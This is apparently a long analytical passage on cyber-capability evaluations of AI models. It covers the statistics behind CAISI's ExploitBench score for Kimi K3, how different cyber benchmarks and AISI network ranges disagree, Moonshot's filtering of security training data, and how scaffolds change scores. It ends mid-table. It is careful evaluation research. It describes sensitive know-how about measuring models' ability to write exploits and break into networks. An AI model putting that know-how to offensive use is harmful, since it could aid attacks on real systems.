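If all the ExploitBench tasks were equally hard, Kimi K3's score of 32% would put it about 69 points above GLM-5.2, which scored 24%, and about 331 points below the leading US models, which averaged 76%. An uncertainty of ±205 points is much larger than the gap with GLM-5.2 but smaller than the gap with the US models, though their own scores are uncertain too. ExploitBench alone therefore gives fairly good reason to place Kimi K3's overall ability below that of the leading US models, but little reason to place it above GLM-5.2's.

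### Sixteen flags for each flaw

The formula for the standard error requires a yes-or-no result for each task, but ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each of its 41 flaws. The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't define its 32%, but CAISI's GLM-5.2 report defines the ExploitBench score as the percentage of available flags that the model captured. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, there are 656 in total, and Kimi K3 captured about 210 of them, or about five per flaw.

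CAISI does not explain how it feeds this partial credit into an IRT model built for right and wrong answers. Treating the flags as 656 separate tasks would give an interval of only about ±28 points, which would be far too narrow. IRT assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one task has no bearing on success on another, but the flags are steps toward the same exploit. In Lee and Brumley's main test, for instance, Mythos Preview made the program jump to a chosen address on 18 flaws and achieved ACE on the same 18, so the last flag added almost no information about Mythos Preview beyond the one before it.

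Counting flags equally also hides how a model earned its score. Suppose Osprey reaches the faulty code on all 41 flaws and takes full control on nine of them. It earns 2 × 41 + 14 × 9 = 208 flags. Wren reaches and triggers every flaw but never gains control, so it earns 5 × 41 = 205. Both score between 31% and 32%, but only Osprey can write a working attack on the browser engine.

A 1PL model cannot recover the difference, because it assigns the same ability to any two AI models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number, whichever tasks they solve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, lists this property, the "sufficiency of sum scores", among the reasons for the 1PL model's special status in measurement theory. The property makes scores simple to interpret when every task measures the same thing. But Kimi K3's overall score on ExploitBench doesn't show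 that it failed to achieve ACE on any of the 41 flaws, so readers need that result as well.

### Is GLM-5.2's margin of error 1 point or 6?

The GLM-5.2 report gives that model's ExploitBench score as 21.4 ± 0.9%, where the ± appears to be one standard error. A simple calculation gives a much larger figure. If each of the 41 flaws were a single yes-or-no trial, the standard error would be

√(0.214 × 0.786 / 41) = 0.064, or about 6 percentage points

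The two figures measure different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. Benchmark accuracy covers only the 41 flaws in the test, so the only uncertainty comes from the model doing better on some runs than others. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which flaws the benchmark's designers happened to include. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, adds in its summary of the paper, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

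A margin of 0.9 points could be reasonable for GLM-5.2's performance on these 41 flaws, but it would be too small for its performance on V8 flaws in general. A margin of 6 points is probably too large, because partial credit makes scores vary less than all-or-nothing scoring would. If GLM-5.2's scores on individual flaws had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error would be 15 / √41, or about 2.3 points. CAISI would need to publish the score for each flaw before anyone else could calculate the right figure.

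CAISI does not say how it calculated the 0.9-point margin, and Lee and Brumley's paper gives no confidence intervals for its main results. All four ExploitBench margins in the report match the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) if n is about 1,968, which is 41 flaws × 16 flags × 3 runs. Lee and Brumley also used three runs. The CTF-Archive margins match the same formula if n is 285, the number of puzzles. CAISI may therefore have counted every flag in every run as an independent trial. This would explain why GLM-5.2's margin is 0.9 points on ExploitBench and 2.9 on CTF-Archive, even though ExploitBench has one-seventh as many tasks.

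If CAISI did calculate it this way, the 0.9 is not quite right for either kind of accuracy, because linked flags cannot substitute for the comparisons each kind requires. Benchmark accuracy requires comparing repeated runs on the same flaws, and generalized accuracy requires comparing one flaw with another.

GLM-5.2's score also rose by more than would be expected from the margin, from 21.4% in the report of 8 July to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. If each score had a standard error of 0.9 points, this 2.6-point rise would be about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone would rarely produce it. CAISI may have changed how it ran the test or how many runs it included, but it does not mention the discrepancy.

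### Why use the method at all?

CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", though the reports don't include the tests behind that judgment. A more flexible model, such as a two-parameter model, also estimates how sharply each task separates strong AI models from weak ones. But this requires estimating a second number for every task, and CAISI's general chart has data from only 35 AI models. With too little data, a complicated model can predict worse than a simple one that is slightly wrong.

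A common scale is also useful because cyber tests go out of date quickly. When models solve nearly all of a benchmark, CAISI can replace it with a harder one and still compare new models with old ones. Plain averages would fall whenever the tests got harder, even if models were improving. Because CAISI commits to its benchmarks in advance, it cannot choose the ones that give the result it wants.

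These advantages are greatest when each model takes several different tests, because its particular strengths and weaknesses then partly cancel out, which can't happen with one test. A score from one test also relies far more on the assumption of a single ability, which does not always hold in other areas. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models on safety benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a dominant common factor can simply be a proxy for a model's size.

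Existing statistical tools can produce intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a family closely related to IRT that can include a separate term for each benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes its own combined capability scores, has switched to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. No statistical method can determine from one benchmark how much Kimi K3's performance would vary across others, but an evaluator can estimate the typical variation from AI models tested on several benchmarks, then widen the interval for a model tested on only one.

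CAISI may already do something like this; its reports do not describe how it calculates the intervals on its charts. In May 2026, it promised a more detailed account of the method "in the near future". It does not appear to have published one, and the Kimi K3 assessment refers readers to the earlier reports.

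## Do different cyber tests give the same answer about a model?

When one model is much better at hacking than another, most cyber tests rank the two the same way. Rankings differ more often when models are close in ability, and the measured gap between the same two models can vary widely from test to test. Both problems matter for Kimi K3 because CAISI's estimate of its overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench.

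### Two benchmarks with different leaders

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 includes four models that took both ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, the set of 285 hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 leads on CTF-Archive by 70.5% to 65.6%. The two gaps are easier to compare in log-odds, the scale that item response theory (IRT) uses:

- ExploitBench: ln(57.2 / 42.8) − ln(40.7 / 59.3) = 0.67 in favor of Mythos Preview
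- CTF-Archive: ln(70.5 / 29.5) − ln(65.6 / 34.4) = 0.23 in favor of GPT-5.5

These gaps would be about 116 and 39 points on CAISI's charts. The comparison is rough because ExploitBench's percentage is based on the stages of an exploit that a model completes, while CTF-Archive's is based on whole puzzles solved.

GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles could be luck. The two scores have standard errors of 2.7 and 2.8 points, so the 4.9-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error. But luck is unlikely to explain why Mythos Preview's lead disappeared. If Mythos Preview had been 0.67 logits ahead of GPT-5.5 on the puzzles too, it would have solved about 82% of them, 17 points more than it did.

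On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead, and GPT-5.5 was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1%. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close together at the top. Opus 4.8 was well behind them with 48.4%, which is closer to GLM-5.2's 39.3% than to either leader's score. GLM-5.2 came last on both benchmarks.

### Predicting one score from the other

These four models also allow a small test of the inference CAISI made for Kimi K3. Suppose CAISI had run only ExploitBench on one of them. The other three models show how much easier CTF-Archive is, which gives a prediction for the missing score. For GPT-5.5, the steps are:

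1. Its 40.7% on ExploitBench is −0.38 in log-odds.
2. The other three models did better on CTF-Archive than on ExploitBench by 0.55 logits on average.
3. The predicted score is therefore σ(−0.38 + 0.55), or about 54%.

GPT-5.5 actually solved 70.5%. The table gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive, predicted | CTF-Archive, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 76% | 65.6% |
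| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 54% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 58% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 35% | 39.3% |

The predictions miss by about 10 points on average. They correctly put GLM-5.2 last and Mythos Preview well above Opus 4.8, but they put GPT-5.5 third when it came first. (Each row uses a different set of three models, which is why GPT-5.5's prediction is lower than Opus 4.8's despite its higher ExploitBench score.)

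Using all four models, the same method predicts that Kimi K3 would solve about 49% of CTF-Archive, level with Opus 4.8. If that prediction were 10 points too high, Kimi K3 would instead be level with GLM-5.2, and if it were 10 points too low, Kimi K3 would solve close to 60%.

The four models also give a first estimate of how much a model's ability varies between benchmarks. The calculations in the previous section used an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 logits for each benchmark. Here, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.42 logits. If both benchmarks contribute equally, that is 0.42 / √2, or about 0.3 logits each, which would make the 95% interval for Kimi K3's overall ability about ±153 points. Four models are far too few to settle the figure, and the true value could easily be 0.5 or more. Neither benchmark includes a network to attack, so the estimate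 doesn't cover differences between exploit-writing and cyber-range results.

### Which rankings hold up

CAISI's older evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covers more models, with scores for seven on CVE-Bench's web-application flaws and the Cybench puzzles.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
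| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

The two benchmarks rank 17 of the 21 pairs of the seven models the same way and three in opposite ways. The remaining pair ties on Cybench. The original DeepSeek R1 comes last on both benchmarks, and its updated version second to last.

The sizes of the gaps between models are much less consistent. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are about level on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 is 27 points ahead on Cybench. Opus 4 beats gpt-oss by more than 24 points on CVE-Bench but trails it slightly on Cybench.

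Adding the four models from the July report brings the total to 27 pairs. The order is the same on both benchmarks in 22 of them and reversed in four. No model in the four reversed pairs leads by 10 points on one benchmark and trails by 10 on the other. A big lead on one test is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is not much worse on another, but weaker evidence that it will lead there too. Kimi K3 trails the leading US models by 44 points on ExploitBench, which is a larger gap than any that reversed. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is only 8 points, so it might not lead on another test.

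### Separate tasks and simulated networks

A cyber range requires a model to link many steps together, so its results could differ more from those on separate tasks.

AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models measured how many months they trailed closed-weight models in each of the two formats. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. This held at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones (TLO), the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it.

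DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on the network. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the narrow tasks, but on TLO it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest cyber models even when new.

AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model can also stall on a range for more than one reason.

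The difference between four months and seven is also less precise than it sounds, because it reflects a single step between Opus releases. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, released about three months earlier, on the network. The difference seems to come from the later steps of TLO. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. For the first third of the attack, then, it matched the same model on the range as on the narrow tasks.

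CAISI's combined cyber score also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. None of the benchmarks behind that score is a cyber range, which probably explains why the result is closer to those from AISI's narrow tasks than to those from TLO.

In April 2026, AISI also reported different results for Mythos Preview on the two formats, with "continued improvement" on its CTFs but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of TLO's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

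Much of that six-step lead came from the three attempts, out of ten, in which Mythos Preview finished the whole attack. The other seven reached about step 18 on average:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7

When Mythos Preview failed, it usually got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 did on average. The main difference was that Mythos Preview sometimes finished, which a test of separate skills cannot measure.

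But Mythos Preview was also strong on the hardest separate tasks. It succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos* (gentic news) gives AISI's later figures for these CTFs: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The "continued improvement" was therefore a large step on expert-level CTFs, at least compared with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

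The same figures help explain the split in CAISI's table. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on both AISI's expert puzzles and CAISI's CTF-Archive, which are separate sets. The two models were also close on TLO, where Mythos Preview completed only one more attack in ten. Mythos Preview had a large lead only on ExploitBench. The small differences are weak evidence, since Mythos Preview's score on the expert puzzles changed by more than four points between AISI's two reports.

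The choice of test has affected a public argument about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes skeptics who argue that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. The CTF results support the claim of parity, but the ExploitBench results suggest that Mythos Preview was considerably better at one of the harder and more dangerous skills.

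Two ranges can also give different results. The April version of Mythos Preview completed TLO but not Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of a network that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI cautions against treating the failure as evidence of a weakness with industrial systems. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

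### Irregular's tests of Kimi K3

The best check on the official assessment of Kimi K3 is Irregular's, which used three sets of tests that neither institute had used. Kimi K3 did well on self-contained problems, but its results weakened as the tasks became more open-ended, and it had no confirmed success on real targets.

Irregular found Kimi K3 especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. The model adapted published exploit techniques, built its own tools and checked that each stage had worked before starting the next. Over long sessions, it kept track of the attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2.

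Together, the test results support the joint assessment's ranking of Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, the other open-weight model. CAISI's ExploitBench scores would be weak evidence by themselves, but Kimi K3 also got further on TLO and solved a long scenario when GLM-5.2 had solved none. Irregular's account also suggests that the main improvement was in long attacks, which ExploitBench would mostly not measure.

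The results on exploits are harder to reconcile. Irregular lists browser exploitation among the problems Kimi K3 solved, yet the model achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) on none of ExploitBench's 41 browser-engine bugs. The tasks probably differ in difficulty. "Browser exploitation" can mean anything from attacking an old flaw with a published method to attacking a recent one behind all of V8's defenses, and Irregular doesn't say where its tasks fall in that range. Kimi K3's results on FrontierCyber, which uses real targets, were similar to those on ExploitBench. It did relevant research but never turned it into a confirmed security impact.

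Irregular sees Kimi K3 as closer to the best closed-weight models than the two institutes do. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Closed-weight models began solving its challenges in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed within months, so Irregular suggests the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks. CAISI, by contrast, places Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models.

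Both can be right, because when a model first succeeds and how often it succeeds are different measures. Kimi K3, for example, has completed TLO, but much less reliably than the best closed-weight models. Irregular also sees reliability and efficiency over long attacks as the main remaining gap, rather than basic security knowledge.

### Did filtering weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Disagreement between tests matters even more when a developer says it has made a model less dangerous. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's skills. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, according to the announcement, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during this training.

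Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data it used partway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at practice tasks. Before the open release, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

It then compared versions with and without the removal on an in-house benchmark. The agent gets a program's source code, a working copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to achieve ACE with the usual protections switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's figures of 33.3% for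 the original Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model.

All four percentages fit a benchmark of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. They would also fit a multiple of 21, but if there were 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered one. Treating the two results as independent samples, the unfiltered model would lead by at least two tasks about a third of the time even if filtering had no effect. The comparison has the right design, because it changes the training data and measures the difference, but it is probably too small to show how much effect filtering had, or even whether it had any.

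"Reduced" here also means only that the released model scored lower than it might have without filtering. It still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so a user who switched from Kimi K3 to its successor would get a much stronger exploit writer. Maier similarly says that removing the data did not bring the ability down to a low level.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is more modest than making Kimi K3.1 Pro safe. It said the model remained behind closed-weight models that had been public for at least three months. V4.1-Flash's higher score fits that aim, though the two scores may differ by only one task.

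Moonshot's benchmark and ExploitBench also gave very different results for Kimi K3. Both test whether a model can turn a known flaw into ACE, and Kimi K3 did so on a third of Moonshot's tasks and none of ExploitBench's. The software, the hints and the number of attempts differed, so both results could be right. But CAISI's zero on ExploitBench doesn't mean that Kimi K3 can never achieve ACE on a serious target.

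In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defenses than AISI's earlier ones and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to the public.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
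| Doing Life Advanced: the attack starts from outside, with no passwords | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: a secured network with no planted route | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

With 10 to 12 attempts per range, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the two models. It could distinguish both from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra models, which solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

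AISI's test can't show that the filtering failed, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare. An unfiltered version might have finished six attempts on Doing Life instead of three. AISI also didn't test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot measured. The filtering could have made the model worse at developing exploits while leaving it just as good at stealing passwords and moving between machines.

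AISI's results show how much ability remained after the filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a small network with basic protections, it refused none of the tasks, and each successful run cost about $42. For someone defending such a network, this matters more than whether filtering made the model solve two fewer exploit tasks. Measuring how filtering affects whole attacks would require running both versions on the same ranges, but Moonshot has released only the filtered one.

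## Does a common underlying ability justify the extrapolation?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects differ. This is the best argument for judging a model's overall cyber capability from one test. If a single general ability explains most scores, any good test partly measures that ability, and so gives some information about skills the test leaves out. CAISI's scoring method assumes such an ability. The assumption can be useful without being exactly true, but the general ability has to explain most of the differences between the models an evaluator wants to compare.

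### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and only modestly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

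A correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks means that one score can account for about 53% (0.73²) of the variation in the other. Predicting one score from the other would then give errors about 68% as large (√(1 − 0.73²)) as guessing the average every time.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between test scores. With one factor, it treats each score as the factor multiplied by a "loading", plus a part specific to that test. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 and a coding test has one of 0.8, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When one factor reproduces most of the correlations, researchers call it a general factor. Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores capturing the most variation, but it doesn't separate out the part specific to each test.

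### Predicting one test from others

Kearns describes 2024 work on "observational scaling laws" in which Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first component captured about 80% of the variation. They used the first three to predict performance on other, more complex tasks, including how stronger models would do based on weaker models' results. This worked better than predicting from the models' size or the computing used to train them.

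*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to hacking. In a check on 38 models, a general score built from other benchmarks predicted results on a left-out benchmark with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for release date alone. The paper then used ratings from a chatbot comparison site as the measure of general ability and forecast that the best agents would solve 66% of Cybench's puzzles by January 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 73.5% in CAISI's tests. The forecast was too low, but it also depended on a prediction of how fast general ability would rise, so the error may not come from the link between general ability and hacking.

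Kearns ran a stricter test on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and tracked model size. In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, size can influence several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model gave two large factors, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one explaining 14%. But Kearns got almost the same split without size, as long as the scores were converted to log-odds. The apparent number of abilities therefore depends partly on the score scale.

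To test how well scores could be predicted, Kearns left out each set of puzzles in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing set to fit the relationship between those abilities and scores on that set, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

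The structured model's errors were also very uneven. The median squared error was 0.53, but two sets of puzzles, Temporal Sequences and Web of Lies, had errors of 5.9 and 4.8 and accounted for almost half the total. Even within one benchmark, predictions for one set of puzzles based on abilities estimated from the other 18 were usually good but occasionally very wrong. Hacking skill could be one of the exceptions, and none of the puzzles involved hacking.

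Newer models also show a strong general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of a leaderboard's benchmarks in July 2026. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variation. When Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation. A single benchmark would usually be a worse guide, accounting for about 62% at a correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but it used data from the same leaderboard, so it adds little independent support.

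The general factor looks weaker when the tests are more varied. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which includes tests of video understanding and computer use, the first component accounted for only about half the variation. An evaluator can't assume that hacking skills are as closely related as the academic and coding tests on a typical leaderboard.

### Why a high correlation may not help with the best models

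In an invented example, each model's score on a test is the sum of its general ability and a part specific to that test. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and the test-specific part has one of 5 points. The correlation between two such tests is the share of the variance that comes from general ability:

15² / (15² + 5²) = 225 / 250 = 0.9

General ability varies much less among the best models. If its standard deviation among them is 5 points, the correlation between the two tests is 25 / 50 = 0.5, even though neither test has changed. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

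| Models compared | Spread of general ability | Correlation between tests | Chance that both tests rank two models the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 15 points | 0.90 | 86% |
| The best models | 5 points | 0.50 | 67% |
| A few close rivals | 3 points | 0.26 | 59% |

Predictions of a model's score on the second test from its score on the first are off by about 7 points across all models and 6 points among the best. The standard deviation of scores is about 16 points across all models but about 7 among the best, so for the best models, these predictions are only slightly better than guessing the group's average.

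*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) ranked 1,348 models using two ways of scoring their answers to the same questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but their top 50s had only 28 models in common. Both rankings came from the same answers, so rankings from two separate benchmarks could overlap even less at the top.

Correlations between benchmarks can also look high because the models tested differ in age. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models released between 2019 and 2025. Almost any test would rank the newest of those models above the oldest, so a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence that two benchmarks would also correlate among models released in the same month.

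Release date doesn't explain the whole general factor, though. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variation, or 77% after removing the trend over time. Zhu's first factor also shrank after an adjustment for release date, from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no change. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Four models are too few to show that the general factor has weakened.

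### Evidence from cyber benchmarks

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) analyzed ten models on 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The first component explained 95% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence for a general cyber ability than it seems, because the tasks were questions about things like the severity of a flaw or the group behind an attack, and none required the model to hack anything.

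The 95% may also reflect that the same tasks are hard for all ten models, rather than that a model strong on one task is strong on the others. The paper describes a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and says the analysis standardized the columns. This would remove each model's average score, and with it most of the difference between strong and weak models, leaving mainly the differences in difficulty between tasks.

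The model rankings show weaker agreement. Two of the benchmarks test how well models rate the severity of flaws, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.29 on Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests put in the same order. The two agreed on about 29 of the 45 pairs, when chance alone would give 22 or 23. The rankings from two tasks on identifying attackers agreed slightly less, at 0.24. Berriche and colleagues attribute these differences largely to incompatible scoring rules, so they may reveal little about the models' skills.

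No published factor analysis appears to cover several hands-on cyber tests, such as exploit tasks, CTFs and cyber ranges. One obstacle is that few scores are public. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for results on CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CVE-Bench, and found them for only two of the models it surveyed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. CAISI must have a larger table of results to produce its cyber chart. Readers could judge its estimate for Kimi K3 much better if it published the correlations between the benchmarks in that table.

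### Why a model's skills can be uneven

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate but rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds until a developer neglects a skill or holds it back. If a model had little security training, its hacking would still improve along with its other skills in the deep world, but would fall behind them in the contingent world.

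Epoch AI found what it considers weak evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score highly on it are relatively good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all Anthropic's Claude models, which fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The component was only borderline significant.

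Specialized training can produce much larger differences. *CyberGym* (2025) tested three models trained for software engineering that did well on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. None scored above 2% on CyberGym, which also involves faulty code but requires the model to reproduce a known security flaw.

A common underlying ability may justify the extrapolation less well when a model has been trained specifically for security work. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes models trained for hacking and compares them with others on CyberGym and CTFs, but uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym only to explore the models' limits. A high CTF score for such a model could reflect training on similar puzzles, so it would be weaker evidence of exploit-writing skill than the same score from a general-purpose model.

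Developers can also filter training data to weaken one skill, as Moonshot says it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the filtering works, a test of that skill will understate the model's overall capability, and a test of another skill will overstate it.

Models may also rank differently on related benchmarks because some are more familiar with the tests. A model may have seen the questions or answers in training (contamination), or it may have practised similar tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models' rankings on related benchmarks became more consistent after every model had trained on the type of task being tested, so some of the original disagreement came from unequal practice. ExploitBench uses public bugs, so a model trained after people published detailed analyses of them could have an advantage that wouldn't extend to new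 bugs.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from filtered answers?

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak exploit results may come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few sophisticated exploits. A model trained on those answers could do well on ordinary benchmarks without learning to attack a browser engine.

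This hypothesis is based on an allegation. The Decoder argues that the joint assessment supports it, because the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards and found abilities that outsiders could hardly have copied. But Kimi K3 would get the same scores if it were just a weaker model facing a very hard test. It also achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own benchmark, so it has some exploit skill.

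A better test would compare Kimi K3 with models that have similar general scores but no suspected distillation. If Kimi K3 were much worse than them at exploits and about equal at programming, the hypothesis would be more plausible. That result would also mean that ExploitBench probably understates Kimi K3's ability at parts of an attack that resemble ordinary computer administration, such as logging in to machines and searching their files.

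### When one score is a good guide

A large lead on one benchmark is much more likely than a small one to predict a lead on another. As a rough illustration, suppose that ExploitBench scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and a correlation of 0.73 with scores on another cyber test. The leading US models lead Kimi K3 by an average of 44 points on ExploitBench, and a model with a lead of that size would have about a 95% chance of leading on the other test. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points, which would give it only about a 62% chance. If the correlation were 0.5, the chances would be 82% and 56%.

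These estimates apply to models whose training resembles that of the models used to measure the correlation. They are much less reliable if the developer trained the model heavily on hacking puzzles or removed security material from its training data. An evaluator who doesn't know how the model was trained should allow for a wider range of possible results.

The other skill also has to be one that researchers have compared with the test. For example, the correlations in these studies provide no evidence about staying undetected, because none of the benchmarks measured it.

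## How much does the result depend on how the test was run?

GPT-5.5 has at least five published scores on ExploitBench, ranging from 29% to 41%. The model and the 41 flaws were the same each time, but the evaluators ran the test differently. A score reflects the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and safeguard settings as well as the model. This matters a great deal for Kimi K3 because CAISI's overall estimate relies on ExploitBench alone, so no other benchmark can reduce any effect of the set-up on that estimate.

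### Scaffolds and coaching

Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench in three ways, which they call arms. In the main arm, every model uses the same simple scaffold and gets no help after the opening instructions. The coaching arm adds reminders to submit existing work if the model has gone 50 turns without submitting anything, to stop opening new lines of work after three-quarters of the turns, and to continue if the model quits early. In the third arm, the developer's own agent software replaces the scaffold. They tested only GPT-5.5 this way, using OpenAI's Codex.

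Each model had three attempts per flaw in each arm. The table counts a flaw if any of the three attempts succeeded. The last column instead gives the average score from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| GPT-5.5's set-up | Flaws with some control inside the sandbox | Flaws with ACE | Cost per attempt | Leaderboard score |
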